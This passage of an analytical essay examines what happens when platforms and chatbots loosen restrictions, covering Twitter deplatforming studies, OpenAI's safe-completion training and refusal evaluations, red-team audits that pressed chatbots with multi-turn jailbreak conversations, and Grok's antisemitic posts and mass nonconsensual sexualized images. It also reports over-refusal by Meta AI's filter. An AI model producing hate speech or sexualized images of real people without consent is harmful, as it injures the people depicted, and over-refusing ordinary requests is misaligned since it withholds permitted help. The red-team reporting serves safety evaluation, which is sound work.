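In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025), Buntain and Snegovaya used account names they had collected in a survey of Twitter users around the 2020 election. They placed the news sites that 793 of these users linked to on a left-right scale, and matched most of the accounts to Reddit accounts with similar habits. Right after the post-January 6 bans, the Twitter users' links became more extreme, by about the distance between the Washington Post and HuffPost on that scale. Within a few weeks the links returned to their earlier level, and they kept moving toward the center. The Reddit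 accounts showed no such pattern.

The study leaves out people who quit. Of 1,778 accounts, 443 were no longer active by April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. Buntain and Snegovaya found little sign of migration, since only 23 accounts linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler after the bans, compared with 16 before. But people can use Gab without linking to it on Twitter. The researchers also warn against reading their results as explicitly causal.

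Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, measured only the share of tweets about COVID vaccines that came from each of 25 communities. After the bans, the odds of a vaccine tweet coming from the community around Trump's account were 14 percent of what earlier trends predicted (an odds ratio of 0.14). If the prediction was 10 percent of tweets, for example, the community would have produced about 1.5 percent. From March 2021 until late 2022, the odds ratio was 0.36, which would correspond to 3.8 percent in the same example.

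Neighboring communities grew instead, with odds ratios of 3.58 for right-wing influencers and 2.74 for right-wing commentators. Vaccine-skeptical communities as a whole went from about 25 percent of vaccine tweets to about 60 percent by the end of 2022. Displacement may not require another website, because readers who lose one account can easily find a similar one on the same site.

Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that Twitter's policies were ineffective in the long run and may have backfired. They consider it highly implausible that an outside event hid a real benefit, because such an event would have had to coincide with the policies, affect mainly skeptics and last for years. The vaccination campaign fits that description rather well, since it began in the same month as Twitter's vaccine misinformation policy, and mandates gave skeptics new reasons to argue throughout 2021. The fall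 in the targeted community is much easier to attribute to the bans than the rise elsewhere is.

The same study also covers the reversal of a restriction, which is rarely observed. When Twitter reinstated Trump's account in November 2022, the odds for his community rose by a factor of 1.85. If that factor applies to the level just before his return, the odds reached about two-thirds of the original prediction (0.36 × 1.85 ≈ 0.67). In the example above, the community's share would have fallen from 10 percent to 3.8 percent, then risen to 6.9 percent, recovering half of the loss.

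That estimate covers less than a month, and Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on medical misinformation in the same week. Trump did not tweet again until August 2023, so the increase came from other people in his community. They may have been responding to his return, to the end of enforcement or to the new owner.

### The general amnesty

On November 24, 2022, after Trump's return, Musk announced a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts, except those that had broken the law or sent egregious spam. Fortune (2022) reported that about 72 percent of participants in a poll on his account had voted for it. Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, compiled a list of more than 67,000 restored accounts and told AFP that it was incomplete.

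BBC journalists examined over 1,100 reinstated accounts with more than 10,000 followers for *The haters and conspiracy theorists back on Twitter*. They found problematic content on over a third. Nearly 190 accounts, about 17 percent, promoted hate or violence, and over 270 spread misinformation, some of which Twitter's rules allowed. Twitter had again suspended just over a dozen of the accounts.

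These figures show that many people returned to what had presumably got them banned, and that Twitter rarely stopped them. They can't show how much harm the amnesty added, because the journalists didn't compare the accounts' behavior before the ban and after reinstatement, or compare them with similar accounts that Twitter had never suspended. Most of the accounts did not post outright hate or misinformation, and in some cases the journalists couldn't tell why Twitter had suspended them, so the amnesty also corrected some mistakes.

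The amnesty also coincided with the staff cuts and other changes at X. X told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it had not given the reinstated accounts any extra scrutiny, according to the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Musk also personally promoted some accounts. Science Feedback's *Misinformation superspreaders are thriving on Musk-owned Twitter* found that he had replied to four of the five misinformation accounts that gained the most influence.

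*Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that retweets also rose for contentious right-wing users who had never left the platform. They rose by 70 percent after the purchase, compared with 28 percent for a group of other users who had bought verification. That is a relative gain of about a third (1.70 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.33), which reinstatement can't explain. The amnesty also began too late to explain the early rise in hate speech that *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found, and the amnesty's contribution to later harm remains unknown.

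### What happens when a ban ends

Studies of ordinary suspensions avoid some of these problems. In *I'll be back*, Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021) found 1,626 accounts that Twitter had suspended around India's 2019 election and restored by that October. Among the 688 that tweeted both before and after their suspension, daily tweets dropped by 54 percent, while a control group's rose by 5.5 percent. The emotional tone of the tweets hardly changed.

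The 54 percent figure is probably too high. Kapoor and colleagues counted everything after June 29 as "post-restoration," but they knew only that Twitter had restored the accounts sometime before October 8, so some must still have been locked for part of that time. Total tweets from these accounts fell by 35 percent between the two halves of the year, and even that drop includes the locked period. Many of the suspensions may also have been for spam or by mistake, which would make the accounts a poor guide to extremists.

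*Evaluating the Effects of Temporary Twitter Suspensions of High-Profile Twitter Users* (Desblancs-Patel, 2023), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, covers more relevant people, but only five of them: Tucker Carlson, Jordan Peterson, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Charlie Kirk and Dave Rubin. Their first tweets after returning got the most engagement in the sample, but the surge didn't last, and their supporters' toxicity stayed mostly stable. This is weak evidence, partly because Musk reinstated only two of the five, Peterson and Greene, and Rubin was away for just a few days.

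Better evidence comes from the study of 101 influencers, in which Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues found that temporary bans reduced attention about as much as permanent ones. If audiences depended only on access to the platform, influencers who got their accounts back should have recovered much more of theirs. Similarly, *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that an extremist forum had about 30 percent fewer users when it came back after a campaign to force it offline, although those who remained quickly became active again.

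Banned users are likely to return if they can. On an average day, 69 percent of the Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts were active on Twitter, nearly seven times the share active on Gettr. After the podcaster Joe Rogan publicly criticized Gettr and left in January 2022, users with Twitter accounts gradually left too, while those banned from Twitter stayed. So lifting a ban probably brings users back fairly quickly, but only part of their audience. Returning users may also be more hostile than they were on the substitute site, because their opponents are on the old one.

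### How much stays away and how much moves

Forecasting requires estimating from this evidence what share of the harm a restriction stops altogether and what share it moves elsewhere.

When a whole service with ready substitutes is removed, the share of activity that stops may be close to zero. Other fringe sites gained about 1.5 times as much activity as Parler lost on desktop, and about 0.9 times as much on mobile. The margins of error are wide, but both figures are consistent with all of the activity moving. For individual influencers, roughly half of the public attention disappeared within a year (43 to 63 percent, depending on the measure), even after accounting for their moves to other sites. The remaining attention is an upper limit on what moved, because some of it never depended on the banned account. Removing access should reduce harm more when the harm relies on a large, casual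 audience, as with the influencers, than when committed people seek it out, as with Parler.

How much harm a loosening does depends on whether the restriction had stopped the behavior or only moved it elsewhere. Suppose a ban removed 100 hateful posts a day from a site, of which 60 moved to a rival and 40 stopped. If lifting the ban brings back half of each, the site gains 50 hateful posts a day, but the internet as a whole gains only 20, because the other 30 were already appearing on the rival.

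## What models produce when they refuse less

The effect of loosening a chat model's refusals depends on what the model has learned to write instead. It might give the user everything they asked for, or it might give general information and leave out the dangerous part.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Until 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models to look at a request and then either comply fully or refuse outright. This approach works well only when the user's purpose is obvious. OpenAI gives the example of two requests for the same information about setting off a firework compound from a distance. Its reasoning model o3 fully answered the one worded like a technical exercise and refused the one that sounded suspicious. The refusal offered little protection, because the user could get the answer by rewording the question.

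Researchers call a request dual-use when the same answer can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. A developer using refusal training must either block many legitimate questions on a topic like virology or let some dangerous answers through.

Safe-completion, the answer-based method that OpenAI adopted with GPT-5 in August 2025, has two stages. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practices on safety-related requests, and two scoring models rate each reply from 0 to 1. One rates helpfulness (*h*), which includes pointing the user to something safer. The other rates safety (*s*), where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between are for borderline cases. The reward is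 the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

One of OpenAI's examples is a question about car thieves' most effective strategies. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing a particular car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Broad overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
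| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The bare refusal, which refusal training would have rewarded, now scores almost zero. The broad overview, which is the answer OpenAI wants, scores much higher, but the answer in the last row scores slightly higher than that. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a mildly unsafe answer can beat a perfectly safe one if it is helpful enough, whereas a severe violation always scores zero. A model trained this way might therefore produce severe harm less often and mild harm more often.

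OpenAI also loosened the underlying rules. Under its old policy, models had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new policy allows general information, as long as it wouldn't make a harmful act materially easier. Models should still refuse to give otherwise permitted information if the user states an intention to hurt someone.

### OpenAI's comparisons

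OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations on sensitive topics, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. It compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. It also ran a controlled experiment with two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training.

OpenAI also asked people to rate the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The raters didn't see the company's policy, so they applied their own idea of what was safe.

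| | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe-completion | Refusal-trained answer more helpful | Safe-completion answer more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 against GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Unsafe answers fell from 13 to 10 percent in the controlled experiment and from 15 to 10 percent between o3 and GPT-5. The worst answers, which reviewers rated clearly unsafe, fell by 33 percent and 50 percent respectively. The controlled experiment is better evidence of the training method's effect, because GPT-5 is also more capable than o3.

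Automated grading produced similar results. From o3 to GPT-5, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on openly malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, the share rose on dual-use requests but stayed about the same on malicious ones. It fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, though OpenAI says the additional failures were probably less severe. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model replaced flat refusals with warnings and safer alternatives.

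The largest difference in severity came from 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the unsafe answers, 42.7 percent of o3's and 14.7 percent of GPT-5's could do moderate or high harm. In the controlled experiment on the same topic, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

The automated grader applied OpenAI's policy, which OpenAI had just relaxed, so its results are open to the same objection as Meta's figures for hate speech. The human ratings largely resolve this objection for illicit behavior, but it remains for hate and sexual content, which the reviewers weren't asked about.

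Those are the areas where OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports setbacks. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with its successor in ChatGPT, a faster version of GPT-5 that skips the long reasoning. The faster version did significantly better on requests for help with violent and nonviolent crime, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged it low in severity. On prompts built to defeat safeguards, the two models were nearly equal. When those prompts concerned crime, for example, 93.4 percent of the newer model's answers were acceptable, compared with 93.7 percent of GPT-4o's.

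### The same prompts, one generation later

An outside test of the same transition seems to contradict OpenAI. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, researchers at Appen, a data-labeling company, had 26 specialists write 726 prompts, half of them with an image, intended to elicit harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. They gave the prompts to two generations of models from four developers and collected 82,256 ratings of the answers from people who didn't know which model had written them.

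The table gives shares of all ratings, calculated from the paper's counts. "Any harm" includes answers rated only mildly harmful, which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. "Severe harm" covers the top two of the five levels, where the consequences would be long-lasting or irreversible.

| | Outright refusals | Any harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 62.8% to 0.4% | 19.2% to 26.6% | 9.4% to 5.5% |
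| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 12.9% to 1.4% | 10.7% to 19.1% | 3.2% to 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 2.1% to 0.8% | 62.4% to 54.9% | 37.6% to 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 31.1% to 40.0% | 38.6% to 33.9% | 20.5% to 18.2% |

The paper gives inconsistent starting figures for GPT and Claude. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts written to elicit harm that produce a harmful answer. In the description of the first round, this rate is 4 to 7 percent for GPT-4o and under 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In an appendix, it is 19 percent for GPT-4o and 9 percent for Claude, rising to 27 and 19 percent in the next generation. If the first-round figures were right, the rate for GPT would have roughly quadrupled or more, but the paper's summary reports a rise of 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, which matches the appendix.

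The higher starting rates are almost certainly correct. They fit the counts of individual ratings, and *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which reported the first round separately, gave rates of 19 percent for GPT-4o and about 11 percent for Claude. So harmful answers became about 1.4 times as common for GPT and nearly twice as common for Claude.

For GPT, mild harm accounts for the whole increase. It rose from 4.0 to 13.9 percent of ratings, while severe harm fell by about two-fifths. A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety would tend to produce this pattern. The change is even clearer excluding outright refusals. When GPT-4o answered, raters found harm 52 percent of the time and severe harm 25 percent of the time, compared with 27 and 5 percent for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 answered nearly everything, presumably including the prompts GPT-4o was most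 likely to refuse.

However, some of the 62-point drop in refusals is only a change in how the model refuses. Raters flagged only generic refusals such as "I can't help with that." A reply that declines, explains why and offers something safer could count as a harmless answer, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to write that kind of reply.

Images account for most of GPT's rise in attack success. The rate tripled on prompts with an image, from 9 to 27 percent, and fell slightly on prompts with text alone, from 30 to 26 percent. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o had refused 83 percent of prompts with an image and 40 percent of those with text alone. Those refusals largely explain its low rate of harm on images, and once they disappeared, images became as risky as text.

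Claude's results are less reassuring because severe harm also rose slightly, although most of the increase was again in mild harm, which rose from 4.9 to 11.0 percent. The paper attributes Claude's relative safety to frequent refusals, but its table shows that GPT-4o refused almost five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude's answers themselves were less harmful than those of the other models, and this remained true for severe harm in the next generation.

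Different people rated the two rounds, 17 in the first and 12 in the second, and raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. A stricter second group could explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it, because that group found less mild harm in the new Qwen model than the first group had found in the old one. Severe harm rose by about one percentage point for Claude, which is small enough that the change of raters could explain it.

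The study can't show that lower refusal rates caused the changes, since each new model differed from the old one in many other ways. Mistral's models became less harmful even though they refused slightly less. But the GPT results on images come close to showing a cause, because harm rose only where refusals had been most frequent.

### How both results can be true

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, but Appen found that it produced harmful answers more often. Most of this disagreement disappears when severity is considered, since both found that GPT-5 gave the worst kinds of answers less often. The rest comes largely from their different thresholds for calling an answer harmful. For example, OpenAI's grader would call a broad overview of how thieves steal cars safe because it complies with the company's new policy, while one of Appen's raters could reasonably call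 it mildly harmful.

The prompts also differed. OpenAI used prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, many of them harmless. Specialists wrote Appen's prompts to elicit harmful responses, and half included images. OpenAI's results are therefore closer to ordinary use, while Appen's better reflect what happens when users try to get something harmful.

The baselines also differed. OpenAI's main comparison starts with o3, and Appen's starts with GPT-4o, which refused most of the prompts outright and so scored well on avoiding harm.

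OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. It chose the prompts, wrote the policy and graded its own models, though it published the setbacks on hate and sexual content. Appen had no model to defend, but its paper contains more errors. The conclusion that severe harm fell is the most reliable, because both sources support it. The size of the increase in mild harm is much less certain.

The Claude and GPT results suggest that, among people trying to elicit harm, a large cut in refusals might raise the share of harmful answers by 40 to 80 percent, with most of the increase in mild harm. Whether severe harm rises or falls seems to depend on what the developer trains the model to do instead of refusing. These figures come from fixed prompts with a single reply each, so they don't account for users who adapt to the new model and keep trying.

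### Four chatbots in mid-2026

Differences between companies' models are far larger than the changes from one generation to the next. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026 on six kinds of harm named in a proposed Canadian law, from cyberbullying of children to terrorism. Another AI model pressed each chatbot for harmful content in conversations of up to 20 turns. The audit counted an attempt as a success only if a judging model found that the chatbot had complied in full.

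The researchers tested the public apps and the APIs, the interfaces other companies use to build on the same models. Meta had no public API at the time.

| | Harmful runs, public app | Harmful runs, API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 62% |
| Claude | 7% | 2% |
| Meta AI | 5% | Not tested |

In a summary for policymakers, Steel and colleagues describe a fortyfold gap between products, but that figure compares Gemini's app with Claude's API. Among the apps that the public uses, the highest rate is about thirteen times the lowest, which is still a large difference for products that look almost identical to users.

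The causes differ too. Claude's resistance seems to come from the model, because it was just as strong through the API. Meta AI relied on a filter that blocked 87 percent of the conversations, usually because of the harmless opening messages, so its low rate came with a lot of over-refusal. Outsiders can't tell what the underlying model would write if Meta relaxed the filter. ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app mostly ran a smaller model, so the audit can't separate the model's effect from that of the app's safeguards.

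These differences affect what loosening would do. If Anthropic made a filter around Claude more lenient, the model would probably still refuse most of these requests. If Meta did the same, it would lose its main protection. Gemini's app had so little protection against these conversations that further loosening could hardly make the rate worse, though people who don't persist might get harmful answers more easily.

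The percentages are rough because each rests on 60 runs, with no more than three for each combination of chatbot, language and harmful goal. In 27 percent of these combinations, the attempt succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The audit also simulates a determined user, so its rates give little indication of how often someone asking in good faith gets a harmful answer.

Google released a new version of Gemini during the audit, and Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests on it. The overall rate changed little, from 58 to 62 percent, but successful attempts to elicit self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those for cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The researchers don't link either shift to a decision by Google to tighten or loosen restrictions. Large swings in a single category can evidently come with a routine update, so a swing that follows an announced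 loosening is weak evidence that the loosening caused it.

### Loosenings that left no recorded incident

Loosening a model's safety behaviors has sometimes led to public harm, but in other cases no incident was recorded. A forecast that counted only the scandals would overstate the danger.

In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to support intellectual freedom, stating that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The only results it published with the revision were on how closely its models followed the document. Those results don't show whether the models became more harmful, because a model can follow more permissive rules perfectly and still do more harm.

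The following month, OpenAI relaxed its rules for images when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The old model had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied something was offensive about those traits. The new rules allowed such edits, as well as hate symbols such as swastikas in educational or cultural contexts, but kept stricter protections for minors.

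OpenAI replaced broad restrictions on images of public figures with an opt-out list, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. This left it to public figures to prevent unwanted images of themselves. A 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney described a flood of images of public figures within weeks, and suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could.

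Neither account measures harm. Jang made a fair point that companies tend to overlook the benefits they lose by refusing, but her post contains no estimate of those benefits or of the harms. The new generator was more capable than the old one and attracted a huge number of users (a claimed million sign-ups in one hour), so even a careful count of harmful images would have mixed the effect of looser rules with the effects of better technology and greater use.

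Meta said that Llama 4, released in April 2025, refused 2 percent or less of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. According to interest.co.nz, less than 1 percent of Llama 4's responses showed unequal refusal rates, and strong political lean was half as common as in Llama 3.3. These figures don't measure whether the additional answers were accurate or harmful.

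Critics objected to the motive and the results. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025) that the change was a blatant ideological overture to the Trump administration. GLAAD complained that Llama 4 brought up conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, in some answers, according to AI Magazine (2025). A model that answers more questions while trying to appear balanced could plausibly cause this harm, since it can treat an established finding as one side of a debate. But the complaint doesn't establish how often this happened or whether Llama 3.3 did it too.

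An outside test of political answers came in July 2026, more than a year after all three changes. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models from five developers, including OpenAI and Meta, were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, was looking for too little speech rather than too much. The result suggests that encouraging models to discuss politics had not made them equally likely to criticize every government. Without a similar test from before the changes, the result can't show whether the changes helped.

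The lack of incidents is more reassuring where harm would have been easy to see. People share images publicly, and journalists were watching ChatGPT's new generator closely, so a large wave of seriously harmful pictures would probably have become news. The lack of such news after March 2025 is therefore fairly good evidence against a disaster, though not against scattered harm to individuals. Political and medical misinformation in a private conversation is much harder to notice. Steel and colleagues observe that a company rarely loses a customer whom its chatbot harms, and that often nobody else learns of the harm.

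The topics involved probably explain more of the difference. These changes mainly affected opinions, satire and offensive material, where a bad answer rarely injures anyone on its own. Changes to how ChatGPT handled users in distress carried a different kind of risk, and the harm took months to surface. A developer could reduce the uncertainty cheaply by running the same tests before and after a change. The Canadian audit required only about $42 in outside service fees and the use of one graphics processor.

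## Grok: harm within hours and days

People can use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, privately through an app and website or publicly through its account on X. Anyone can tag that account under a post, and its answer appears in the thread. In July 2025, the account praised Hitler less than a day after a change to its instructions. In the nine days from December 31, it posted more than 4.4 million images, of which at least 1.8 million were probably sexualized images of women. xAI had deliberately loosened Grok in some way before both episodes, but it blamed the worst results on mistakes.

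### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and made the prompt public, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). This let outsiders see the next change.

The July change was deliberate. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly." Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had told the model to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the new instruction was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect."

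A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code behind Grok's X account brought back old instructions the company had stopped using. By the next morning, staff had noticed that something was wrong. Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8, when xAI disabled the account's replies.

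To find the cause, xAI tested individual lines in the instructions and blamed three. In these lines, Grok was instructed to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to go along with hate speech already in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

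xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3, although the prompt for the newer Grok 4 still allowed such statements if they were well supported, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The posts caused one more problem after the fix. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler." xAI had to adjust the prompt again, as Willison (2025) noted on July 15.

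By xAI's account, the episode was mostly an accident, not a deliberate loosening. The timing partly supports this, because the deliberate instruction had been in place for about a day before the old ones came back. But the first of the three lines that xAI blamed gave almost the same permission as the instruction it had just deliberately added, and someone at xAI had presumably written that line too. Both were in force during the 16 hours, and xAI described its experiments only in outline, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. xAI also removed the deliberate permission from Grok 3, which suggests that it didn't consider that permission harmless.

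A public chatbot can also go wrong this quickly when its developers haven't loosened its safety behaviors. In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours. Some of the speed in Grok's case therefore came from exposing a chatbot to the public, and the change in instructions determined what users could get it to say.

### The image editor of December 2025

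xAI had allowed sexual content for months before the flood of images. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" for its image generator in August 2025. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, described this in a stock market filing as one of several modes designed to produce "less reserved" output, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Grok's willingness to alter photos of real women was also known. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media from May 2025, whose headline was that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X.

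In late December, X let users edit images with Grok in one click, including photos that other people had posted. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that requests to undress women grew rapidly over the following days. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Requests peaked on January 2. That day, French officials told X that some of the images were clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026).

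The editor still worked on January 6, when X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. X did not restrict image generation to paying users until the night of January 8 to 9.

Much of the delay can't have been due to slow detection, since six of those nine days came after the French complaint. In July, xAI had switched off Grok's replies within hours of noticing a problem. It may have acted faster then because nobody at xAI wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, whereas many of the pictures were of a kind the company had chosen to allow.

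### What xAI allowed and what it called a lapse

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited the sexualization of children, so those images broke its own rules. The company called the cases "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards," according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

xAI's image editor let users put adult strangers in bikinis without their consent, and it posted the results publicly. xAI did not block edits that put real people in revealing clothing until January 14. Before that, X relied mainly on deterring users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026).

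The word "lapse" therefore describes very little of what happened. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) sample, 101 of the 12,995 sexualized images (0.8 percent) appeared to show children. Some of the rest may also have broken xAI's rules, but most were the predictable output of a feature working as designed. Musk was still defending a permissive standard in March 2026, when he said that Grok's image generator allowed anything allowed in an R-rated movie. That standard makes sense for invented characters, but not for real people who, unlike actors in an R-rated movie, never agreed to appear.

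### Counting the images

Three groups measured Grok's output of sexualized images. In their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, covers the first days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's counts.

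| | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 of 4.6 million | People in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 of 4.4 million, all from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

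The two totals are closer than they look because the CCDH also counted men and children. If women made up 81 percent of its sexualized images, as they did among the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, its total for women would be about 2.4 million. The CCDH's broad definition and the newspaper's cautious one probably explain the remaining gap of 0.6 million.

With 20,000 images, random error in the 65 percent figure is less than one percentage point, so the definition of "sexualized" matters far more than the sample size. That definition included pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. The CCDH also did not look at the original photos or prompts, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total therefore includes images of people who asked for a bikini picture of themselves as a joke, and perhaps of some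 who were already wearing one. The number of sexualized images made without consent must be lower than the total.

It is probably not much lower, though. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies were under another person's post. These figures cover every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. Only 6 percent of the images showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people in them were private individuals or minor influencers.

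The CCDH's estimate for children, 23,338, is much less certain because it extrapolates from 101 images. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Bouchaud reported that 2 percent of images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, but many of these were not sexual. He checked them by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. There would be about 7,000 such images if the same share applied to all 4.6 million. His sample covers mostly earlier days, so both figures may be right.

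Other estimates from the time suggest a similar scale. TechSpot reported a researcher's figure of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives the same number per day, which must be an error, because 1.8 million images in nine days averages more than 8,000 an hour.

The best evidence of sudden growth is the total number of images Grok posted, which rose 14-fold, from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts to more than 4.4 million in the next nine. No one measured what share of the earlier images was sexualized, but even if all of them had been sexualized images of women, the number of such images would still have risen almost sixfold.

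### Whether the restrictions worked

Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported that critics called the paid-only rule of January 9 "insulting" and "not effective." Paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images, and the web version still did so for free, according to Futurism (2026). Still, Conger and colleagues found that the rule significantly reduced the number of images on X. Part of that drop might have happened without the rule, since requests had already been falling for a week.

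On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Afterward, the public account largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. On January 15, X users could still see 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

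*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the private chatbot. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images* (Irish Examiner) reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67 percent) on January 27 and 28. In 17 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had told Grok that they would use the picture to degrade the person. The drop between rounds could easily be due to chance because there were so few prompts.

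OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused every identical or nearly identical request. xAI later argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). No developer can stop every attack, but the other chatbots' refusals weaken xAI's argument, especially since the reporters asked openly and even volunteered reasons to refuse.

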